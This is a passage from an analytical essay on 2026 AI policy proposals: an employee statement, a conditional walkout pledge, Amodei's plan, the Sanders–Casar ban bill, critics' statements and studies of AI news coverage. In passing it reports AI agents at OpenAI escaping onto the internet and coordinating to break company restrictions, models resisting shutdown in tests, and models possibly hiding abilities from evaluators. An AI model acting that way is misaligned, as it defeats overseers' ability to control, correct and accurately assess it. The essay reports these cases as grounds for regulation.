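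Accurate headlines were not much longer than inaccurate ones. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) states the whole request, though it wrongly calls all the signatories researchers. NBC also used the word "tools". Nolan reported that the employees wanted help to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", and The Next Web stated that the statement "is not a call to stop". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), a round-up of that week's rival manifestos, labeled its summary of the statement "Build the brake".

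The inaccurate versions had some basis. Altman had said in a podcast that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and several signatories were individually calling for a slowdown. A journalist who quoted Gao without Hadfield could easily give the impression that everyone wanted to slow down now. The Decoder avoided this by quoting Achiam and Sawyer and explaining that the signatories disagreed.

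### The proposal for a conditional walkout

Two months before the statement, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* had proposed an answer to Sinofsky's remark that "they could just stop", a pledge under which employees of all the leading labs would carry out a slowdown together. *Pacing the Frontier* instead asks a government to prepare for a slowdown.

The idea came partly from biology, where researchers who had pioneered work towards "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules) had agreed to halt it because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. AI employees could take a sabbatical or unpaid leave, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. They would not have to resign or go on strike.

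A secure website would check where signers worked and keep their names secret until the pledge took effect. In the meantime it would publish the number of pledges at each lab without naming the lab. According to the proposal, even an unfinished count would probably impress governments more than an open letter, because the signers would have agreed to make a sacrifice. If hardly anyone signed, that would be evidence against letting the industry regulate itself.

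The threshold would be very difficult to reach. The pledge would take effect only with enough signatures at every lab on a provisional list that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Mowshowitz noted that *Pacing the Frontier* had no signatories from xAI. Even if everyone who had signed the statement by then had also signed the pledge, and the threshold had been one person per lab, nobody would have had to stop work.

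Leaving out the slower labs would make the threshold easier to reach but the walkout less useful. A commenter on the proposal estimated that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI employees to take part. Including Chinese labs would be harder still, since their employees might face government scrutiny as well as losing their jobs. Foreign employees in the United States would also take a serious risk, because those on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs.

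The proposal's author could not run the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up. A few people have acted on their own. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, resigned in September without waiting for colleagues at other labs to do the same.

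## The competing legislative proposals of autumn 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed in July, called for tools to slow AI development but did not specify who should use them or when. By the end of November, two American proposals had given very different answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to keep developing AI under a regulator that could block dangerous training runs. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to halt advanced AI development until a regulator exists and to ban superintelligence permanently. Neither plan comes from independent safety researchers, and Amodei's own company would be subject to the rules he proposes.

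### Amodei's plan

Amodei's demands grew over the year. In June, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Quartz (2026) reported that the rules would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have applied only to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. In September, Amodei proposed three further steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, joint control of the pace of AI by industry and democratic governments, and talks with China on safety while the United States kept its limits on chip exports.

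On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. Embedded evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees.

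The government could also block models that pose an unacceptable risk. In June, Anthropic proposed giving it this power over deployment. The November version extends the power to "internal frontier training" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). This is a big step because a company can lose control of a model, or let somebody steal it, long before deploying it.

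The fourth principle is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei puts the wait at 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters, as cited by Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*.

Such a rule would slow development most when it was fastest. Even if every model could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. The rule would probably matter much less now, because a new generation takes months anyway and researchers could continue with older models while they waited. The word "significantly" leaves a loophole. A company could make many small improvements, none big enough to trigger the wait, unless the regulator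 compared each model with the last one that had undergone the wait.

The last principle is to control how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry. In September, Amodei had suggested either limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research or blocking models that reach a given level of capability without matching safety and security. He now prefers the second option, which Parekh says rewards companies for making models safer. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, though, because inspectors can count chips. Capability thresholds depend on tests, which can miss some of a model's abilities, including any it hides.

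Parekh thinks the capability thresholds and the power to block training together amount to "something close to a license to train". This is a fair description. The plan is considerably stricter than the phrase "no pause" suggests, because an agency could refuse to let a company train its next model, perhaps for years.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible, but he gives no test for deciding this. In February, Anthropic had dropped a more specific commitment to pause.

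Anthropic has begun to follow a weaker version of the plan on its own. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he wants in law. That is consistent with his view that a company loses ground by holding back alone, but it also means Anthropic has taken on only a small part of the burden. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors don't seem to have expected the plan to hurt the company.

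### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill would also halt advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had rules for reviewing models. In effect, it combines PauseAI's main demand with ControlAI's.

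The ban would apply to any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance. The summary by Sanders and Casar extends this to any system that someone could "easily" modify to do so, which would include a model that a company kept just below that level and left its customers to modify. The ban would also apply to any system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government, even if the system was not better than people at most things.

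A company that broke the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves it, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence. Under a definition as broad as the first one, that might include models people already use at work.

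The published descriptions of the bill are not entirely consistent about less powerful systems. According to the summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. But *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists systems with such abilities among those the bill would ban. Under the first description, a company whose model resisted shutdown in a test would have to fix the model. Under the second, the company might have committed a crime by building it.

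Sanders and Casar justify the bill mainly by recent events. Their release describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. These incidents are good evidence that companies can't fully control their current systems, but weaker evidence for a permanent ban, since the same failures could support Amodei's tests and inspections.

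The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, but the sponsors' release that day called it "forthcoming". It has not become law. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to start again in the new Congress either way.

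On the day of the announcement, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a competing bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the federal standards institute would publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, pointed out that companies would be free to ignore the guidelines, so the bill would require almost nothing of them.

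### The two plans side by side

| Provision | Amodei's plan | Sanders–Casar bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the law restricts | Training, internal use and release of frontier models judged too dangerous; use of a much stronger model to build its successors | All advanced AI development at first; superintelligence permanently |
| What triggers the restriction | An unacceptable risk, or capabilities that have outrun safety and security; for the wait, a significant jump in capability | For the pause, the law itself; for the ban, meeting the definition of superintelligence |
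| Who decides | A qualified government agency, with help from licensed testers | A new cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of experts |
| How it ends | A block ends when safeguards catch up; the wait ends after perhaps 60 to 90 days | The pause ends when the agency has rules and a review process; the ban does not end |
| Other countries | Export controls on chips, no remote access to data centres for China, protection against theft, and talks with China on safety | International agreements to ban superintelligence, coordination with allies, and export controls |

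The plans differ most in what a company may do while nobody knows how dangerous its next model is. Amodei would let the company go ahead unless an agency found an unacceptable risk, while Sanders and Casar would make it wait until there was an agency to check for such risks. Safety researchers had much the same argument in 2023 over responsible scaling policies.

Once the new agency was reviewing models, the two systems could look rather similar for anything short of superintelligence. A company would submit its model, and officials would test it for much the same dangers and could reject it. Even the permanent ban might make less difference than it seems to, because an agency that applied Amodei's rule strictly would never approve a superintelligence if nobody found a reliable way to align one. But a lenient agency might approve one anyway. The Sanders–Casar agency would not be allowed to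 approve one, however good the evidence became.

The length of the Sanders–Casar pause would depend on how quickly the government could set up the agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, took a year to open, and its major rules took longer. A president could also prolong the pause by appointing nobody to the agency, or end it with minimal rules. Amodei's plan has the opposite weakness, because development would continue while an understaffed agency found few unacceptable risks.

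Both plans use export controls, but for different purposes. Amodei wants to deny China chips so that American companies can slow down and still stay ahead. He would also add strong security for model weights and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Sanders and Casar would use export controls to help prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, including the United States. It is unclear whether China would join an agreement to ban superintelligence while America was restricting its chips, or whether it would discuss safety on Amodei's terms.

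The Democrats take control of both houses in January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever the Democrats pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate on safety. A veto would be a problem for both plans, but presumably a bigger one for a bill that includes prison sentences for executives.

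### What others made of Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei's renewed call for Congress to regulate AI got a mixed reception, at least among people who worry about the same risks, although Terry (2026) reported a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" in the National Review post *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk full-time but doesn't work for a lab, mostly wants to amend the plan rather than reject it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he strongly agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter safety laws than Congress does, and that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from being sued. Companies often oppose both positions. He would let federal law preempt state law only on more ordinary matters, such as content labels and deepfakes. He also agrees that the United States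 has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

Mowshowitz objects to the theory behind the plan. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small", and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but he doesn't think care and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. An agency run by people who agree with Amodei would therefore approve models that Mowshowitz thinks nobody should build.

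Mowshowitz also questions Anthropic's reason for being at the frontier. Amodei calls the company's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, good candidates choose to work there because of it, and rivals copy the practice to compete for staff. Amodei admits in a footnote that this also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could then get much of the benefit from second place without pushing everyone else to go faster. Amodei answers that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is true on some occasions and not on others.

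Dave Karpf, who studies political communication and is not a safety researcher, rejected the September version more firmly. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doesn't believe that the industry can restrain itself. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he criticises Amodei's comparison between bank supervisors and METR, the nonprofit whose evaluators work inside Anthropic, because bank supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties, and METR can't impose any. Amodei partly meets this objection in the November essay, where he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and asks for evaluators required by law.

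Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman offered an alternative. They called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as they proved their safeguards. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. Parekh notes that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Altman, whose company had just paused voluntarily, was therefore asking for weaker rules than Amodei, who considers pausing infeasible. Whether a company head uses the word "pause" is a poor guide to how strict his proposal is.

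### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture is when an industry gets the government to write or apply rules for the industry's benefit. Sacks had attacked Anthropic on similar lines in 2025, when 404 Media quoted him accusing the company of an agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California". Anthropic had by then opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and backed California's SB 53.

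Amodei's plan would help Anthropic in some ways. A company with thousands of staff can absorb the cost of assessments and embedded evaluators more easily than a newcomer that has just crossed the threshold. The controls on chips and distillation would hold back Chinese developers, some of which sell cheaper models. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering.

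Other parts of the plan do not fit the charge of regulatory capture well. A company seeking to capture its regulator would normally want a single weak federal law that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both provisions, and he asks for an agency that could stop Anthropic's own training runs. The June thresholds would have exempted small companies. This doesn't prove that his motives are pure, but even if they were not, the plan would restrict the leading companies, and Congress could easily keep the tests and drop the parts that mainly protect Anthropic's lead.

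Sacks's charge also can't explain the Sanders–Casar bill, which would do far more damage to Anthropic than to a small start-up. Tyler Johnston, who runs a campaign group called the Midas Project, answered a broader version of the charge in September, when many accounts on X were claiming that people who warn about AI are part of a paid campaign to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) concedes that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings and deserve scepticism. But he argues that the people spreading the accusation are largely industry insiders and political groups with their own interests. Two months later, Johnston signed a statement attacking Anthropic, which would be odd if he were working for the company.

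### "Not a safe AI company"

*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, staff and the public while weakening its promises and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject the company's attempt to amass power.

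The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, made more specific charges. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists three: that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The last charge is nearly the opposite of Sacks's. He thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation because regulation would help the company, while the Center for AI Safety thinks Anthropic has resisted regulation that would have restrained it. Both could be partly right if Anthropic supported some bills and tried to soften others.

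The statement's website names about ninety signatories, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The named signatories include Soares of MIRI, Tegmark, Krueger, Miotti, and the heads of both PauseAI organisations. They also include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, two novelists, a former prime minister of Nepal, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. Émile Torres also signed, having earlier accused supporters of the worldview behind the 2023 pause letter of causing the problem they feared.

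Judging by the affiliations given, only about ten of the ninety work mainly on AI safety research, including Geoffrey Irving, Stephen Casper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Roman Yampolskiy. Slightly more are mathematicians. The "Nobel and Turing winners" in the headline of Constantin's article are an economist, a physicist and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Hinton and Bengio, whom many readers would have expected, are not on the list. Neither is Russell, though the executive director of his research centre at Berkeley is. The three may have refused or not been asked.

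People with such different views could sign because the statement doesn't propose any policy. Verdon and the heads of PauseAI could hardly agree on a law, but they can agree that one company shouldn't dominate AI. Hendrycks said that coalition members "disagree on almost everything". The signatures therefore can't show how many safety researchers want a halt, or what signatories think of Amodei's five principles, which he published 12 days later. A researcher could sign the statement and still hope that Congress adopts all five.

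Hendrycks's part in the 2026 statement is a clear case of a safety researcher acting as a public advocate. In 2023 he left policy out of the extinction statement so that experts who disagreed could sign together, and Amodei was among the company heads who signed. In 2026 he used the same method, a short text with no policy in it, against Amodei's company, Anthropic. The new statement is mostly about a company's conduct, on which a mathematician or a novelist has no special knowledge, while the extinction statement was about a danger that its signatories had studied or were helping to create. Readers can check the new statement's claims about Anthropic's lobbying and investor pitch for themselves, and those claims should count for more than the signatories' prizes.

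Some of the signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic. ControlAI's website lists Hendrycks as an adviser to xAI. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. These interests are no better a reason to dismiss the signatories' criticism than Anthropic's profits are to dismiss Amodei's plan, but anyone who discounts one side's argument because of its interests should also discount the other's.

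The statement's introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are also racing, but singles out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". That is a reasonable complaint about advertising, but it would not apply to a company that raced without ever mentioning the danger. Amodei replies to the main accusation in his November essay, writing that the Race to the Top is about proving to other companies that responsible practices can work, not about beating them to powerful AI. He concedes that leading the field also accelerates it, and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension. The signatories who work on safety would mostly agree with him about the tension, but disagree that Anthropic's influence on its rivals has been worth the extra speed.

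## How news coverage shapes the field's public image

Human extinction is a small part of AI news, at least in the coverage that anyone has measured. The usual method is content analysis, in which people or software sort a large set of articles by fixed rules. The results help to test two common complaints, that the press exaggerates AI risk and that it lets companies shape the story. They are less informative about the image of AI safety researchers, because no published analysis appears to count those researchers separately and the two most detailed ones cover articles only up to 2022 and 2024.

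### How much AI news is about safety

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 31,252 articles that news sites in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the negative effects of AI in each article and sort them into seven risk categories. It found negative effects in 12,385 articles. Of the American articles in this group, 37.3% mentioned social, economic or environmental harm and 31.1% mentioned malicious use. Only 20.0% mentioned failures, limitations or dangerous abilities of AI systems themselves, the category closest to what safety researchers study.

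Even this category is mostly broader than extinction, since it includes chatbots with guardrails that people can easily break. Israel had the highest share of the six countries, at 21.4%. At most about 2,650 of the 31,252 articles, or 8.5%, can therefore have mentioned any risk of this kind. Some stories about AI-designed weapons will be classified under malicious use instead, but extinction can't have been a dominant theme of these articles. However, the software retrieved only 17.5% of the articles it looked for, and paywalls blocked many of the others, so big subscription newspapers are probably under-represented.

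Outlets also use "AI safety" differently depending on their politics. Left-leaning American sites wrote about systems that work badly, and right-leaning ones about AI that could "annihilate" humankind or escape control. Allaham and colleagues support this contrast with quotations rather than a count of extinction stories, and they had only about 460 articles from the right-leaning sites. If the pattern is real, conservative readers will mostly know the field for its warnings of catastrophe, while progressive readers may think it is about unreliable chatbots.

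Studies of leading newspapers also found few predictions of doom. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three American dailies tended to be cautious and wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal wrote most often about effects on society and the economy.

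*Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester study of the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo, found a different kind of distortion. It reports that the newspapers were less admiring of AI between 2020 and 2023 than critics assume, but kept returning to an idea of "open-ended technological inevitability". Readers who have read for years that AI is coming whatever people do will probably find a halt unrealistic before hearing any argument for one.

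North American coverage of AI is unusually cautionary. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which compares news from around the world, attributes much of this to the region's journalism in general, which is more negative about other subjects too. The difference in AI coverage shrank substantially once the researchers allowed for that.

### Who gets quoted

News coverage of AI has long relied heavily on company sources. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen studied eight months of coverage in six British outlets in 2018 for the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was six times as many as relied on government sources and nearly twice as many as relied on academics.

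*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers 1,588 articles from eight newspapers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Trained coders recorded each interpretation of AI and who offered it. Journalists offered 62.6% of the interpretations, people from business 13.4%, scientists 11.5%, non-scientific experts 6.3% and politicians 3.2%. Interest groups, ordinary citizens, the military and the courts shared the remaining 3%. Excluding journalists, people from business offered about 36% of the interpretations and scientists about 31%, so scientists were better represented than in the British study.

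None of these categories corresponds to safety researchers. A safety researcher at OpenAI would presumably count as business and one at Berkeley as science, while one at a nonprofit might count as a scientist or a non-scientific expert. The set of articles also ends on 17 November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT's release and well before anyone had campaigned for a pause.

When Zai and colleagues repeated the count with software that picked out names, politicians' share rose from 3.2% to 32.8%. The software counted anyone who was the subject of a sentence, whether or not the article gave their views. Large automated studies of who "speaks" in AI news therefore warrant some caution.

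Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) covers 12,000 articles published in 500 outlets in 2025. Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27%, Nvidia's Jensen Huang 13% and Dario Amodei 4%. Carma sells media monitoring, so its method is harder to check than an academic study's. Its figures suggest that readers in 2025 were far more likely to see OpenAI's views on risk than those of Anthropic, which presents itself as the cautious company. The proportions may well have changed in 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown and Anthropic went public.

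Some evidence suggests that relying on company sources affects the tone of coverage. Vicsek and colleagues found more positive coverage when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. The type of story could explain part of this, since a short report on a product launch is likely to be cheerful and to quote only the seller. In the articles Zai and colleagues studied, too, business people and politicians were the most euphoric about AI. Citizens, interest groups and non-scientific experts more often described it as a disaster than as a salvation.

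None of these studies measures how often the press distinguishes one policy from another. Zai and colleagues come closest with a "public accountability" category, but it covers every question of regulation and responsibility, including the teaching of digital skills. Stories about a permanent ban and about incident reports would both go there. The misleading headlines about the July employee statement show that journalists sometimes confuse a request for tools with a request for a slowdown, but nobody knows how often this happens.

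### Guides to the factions

Several writers have published guides to the groups in the AI debate. Most of these guides sort people by what they fear or believe, which is a poor way to find out what they want governments to do.

Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley*, published on 31 March 2023 while the pause letter was in the news, introduced Eliezer Yudkowsky as an "AI safety evangelist" and mentioned his willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Readers new to AI safety would have learned about it through the most drastic proposal then in circulation.

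A Washington Post guide from the same year, available as ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, includes an entry on AI safety, which explains that the phrase used to refer to practical problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The guide acknowledges that the groups it covers are fluid and that insiders disagree about definitions. But its introduction calls them "strange but influential subcultures" and describes one as a "sect" that is certain AI could kill everyone.

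In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, the security expert Schneier groups people with different policy views into one faction. He describes a frightening vision in which AI wipes out all life on Earth, then writes, "These are the A.I. safety people". He names Hinton and Bengio as members. Both fear extinction, but only Bengio was among the prominent signatories of the letter calling for a pause in AI development. The same faction would have to include Carlsmith, who wants governments to build the means to slow AI development, and Yudkowsky, who wants them to stop it immediately.

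Kaste's (2025) NPR story, carried by KPBS, makes a distinction that is easy to miss and that most of the faction guides leave out. It attributes the wish to slow or halt AI development only to some "AI Doomers", while AI safety researchers merely "say there's a chance" that a superhuman AI would quickly wipe people out.

Most listeners would probably miss the difference between the two groups, though, because Kaste doesn't explain it or say that many safety researchers who see such a chance of doom don't want to stop AI development. The story pictures Soares, who belongs to both groups. "Researchers into AI safety" also sounds like all of them, whereas the story uses "some" for both the doomers and the AI researchers who have long warned of doom. One extra sentence about researchers who share the fear but oppose a halt would have made the difference clear.

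Justen's newer *A guide to the AI tribes* began as a talk for people about to become AI journalists. It starts with cases that don't fit a simple division, such as Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren taking the same side on an AI bill. These cases seem worth teaching to reporters because they show that a person's worldview can be a poor guide to their position on a particular law.

News coverage can also sort people by the policies they support, as Axios did in August 2026 when it mapped that summer's manifestos by date and proposal. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. Huang defended open models, and Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips. The map made each person's position clear, but it largely covered company heads, whose proposals are easy to find because they publish them as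 essays. Mapping safety researchers' views this way would take many interviews, since most of them have never published a plan.

### "Doomers" and the loudest voices

The word "doomer" makes the confusion worse, because people use it for anyone who talks about AI catastrophe, whatever policies that person supports. In April 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has written a book about the backlash against technology companies, accused the mass media of promoting "AI Doomers" (Weiss-Blatt, 2023). Her three examples were Altman, Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, a campaigner who was then warning audiences about AI in a talk called *The AI Dilemma*. Altman was running the company that had just released GPT-4, while Yudkowsky wanted all such companies shut down.

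Critics also apply the word "doomer" to research. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AI society AAAI, told Scientific American that he had declined to answer AI Impacts' survey because many of its questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He was describing the assumptions behind the questions, not anyone's views on what to ban.

"AI safety" has become just as vague. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared it to "election integrity", which everyone supports but defines differently. Both terms probably hurt the researchers' image, but this is a guess. Nobody seems to have tested how readers' opinion of a researcher changes when an article calls them a doomer, though the experiment would be easy to run.

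Another common explanation is that journalists seek out the most extreme people, but AI as a subject may produce extreme stories even if reporters choose their sources fairly. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt argues that the panic over AI has been far more extreme than the earlier one over social media. When she asked prominent AI journalists why, they gave plausible reasons that concern the technology itself. One answered that AI could potentially do much more than Facebook ever could, and another that few transformative technologies are seen as an existential risk.

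In the best recent example, from September 2026, a junior employee's warning got more attention than earlier ones from better-known people. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the employee, almost certainly Jacob Coxon, had been at Anthropic for four months and "drove the national conversation" by warning that AI could end humanity. The warning already had 142 million views on X. Axios notes that many people, including Amodei, had issued warnings before. Evidently, a resignation with a stark warning reaches far more people than a careful essay by someone better known.

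Still, the episode began on social media, and one viral post can't show whom newspapers usually quote. The content analyses found that coverage leans towards executives and everyday uses of AI instead, but they may be out of date. Axios wrote in the same article that X "and now mainstream media" were full of horror stories about AI, and no published count covers that period.

The evidence that journalists present the debate as a fight is weaker still. The faction guides are built around conflict, as their titles show, but people write such guides to explain a conflict. A fair test would count how many ordinary news stories about AI policy describe two camps when the sources hold several positions, but no study here has done that.

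### What extinction headlines do to readers

Critics of the pause letter and the extinction statement worried that talk of doom would distract people from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to some of these critics, quotes a Nature editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Nature was also concerned about regulation and action, but the claim about public attention is the easiest to test.

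In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether news about existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risk, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

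Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how large the impact would be. Extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of present harms.

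| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

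The adjusted P values account for the large number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Only one result in the table, the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, supports the distraction claim. It just misses the threshold, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Five of the other six results are too uncertain to mean much. The remaining one is the clearest in the table, and it shows a small increase in worry about present harms.

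Whichever headlines they read, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and thought those harms were more likely. So reading about extinction does not seem to make the public worry less about present harms. But reading five headlines once is very different from reading the news for years, and the experiments couldn't test whether extinction stories take up space in newspapers or lawmakers' time. People who call these stories a distraction are often thinking of regulators and research money, so the result removes only one of their arguments.

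*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post by someone who takes existential risk seriously, welcomed the finding but objected to the tweet in which Hoes announced it, which contrasted bias, misinformation and job loss with "sci-fi doom". The post called this phrase inappropriate, but added that any bias Hoes had would be against the existential-risk side, which makes the result more convincing.

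Extinction stories may also help campaigners less than the campaigners' critics assume. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. The team has links to advocacy and wants public involvement, so it had no reason to play down a message that worked. If campaigners follow this advice, it will be harder to tell from their public messages what they privately fear most.

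All of these experiments measure what people think about AI, and no published study appears to have asked the public what it thinks AI safety researchers want. A survey could ask people to guess what share of safety researchers support a pause, a permanent ban or only safety tests, and then compare the guesses of regular readers of AI news with everyone else's. Until somebody runs such a survey, the claim that the press has given the field a false image rests on examples such as the NPR story.

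### Have funders inflated the coverage?

Weiss-Blatt thinks that news coverage is distorted mainly by too much attention to extinction, and that organised campaigns are partly responsible. In 2023 she called *The AI Dilemma* "Panic-as-a-Business" and said it scared people with dubious survey statistics. She told Scientific American that effective altruists had been setting the agenda for the AI industry and its regulation, and that "backlash is coming".

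Grace, whose survey has received money from effective altruism's funders, replied that the charge of being an effective altruist is hard to answer. "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something," she said. She added that she had written one of the best pieces arguing against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people assume.

Some of the money does go directly to journalism. To his credit, Justen discloses at the top that he works for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which receives funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which he calls "a major player in this story". Coefficient Giving also pays for much of the research on AI risk that these journalists cover. That is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that the money changed any article. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing reporters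 who had this support with similar reporters who did not.

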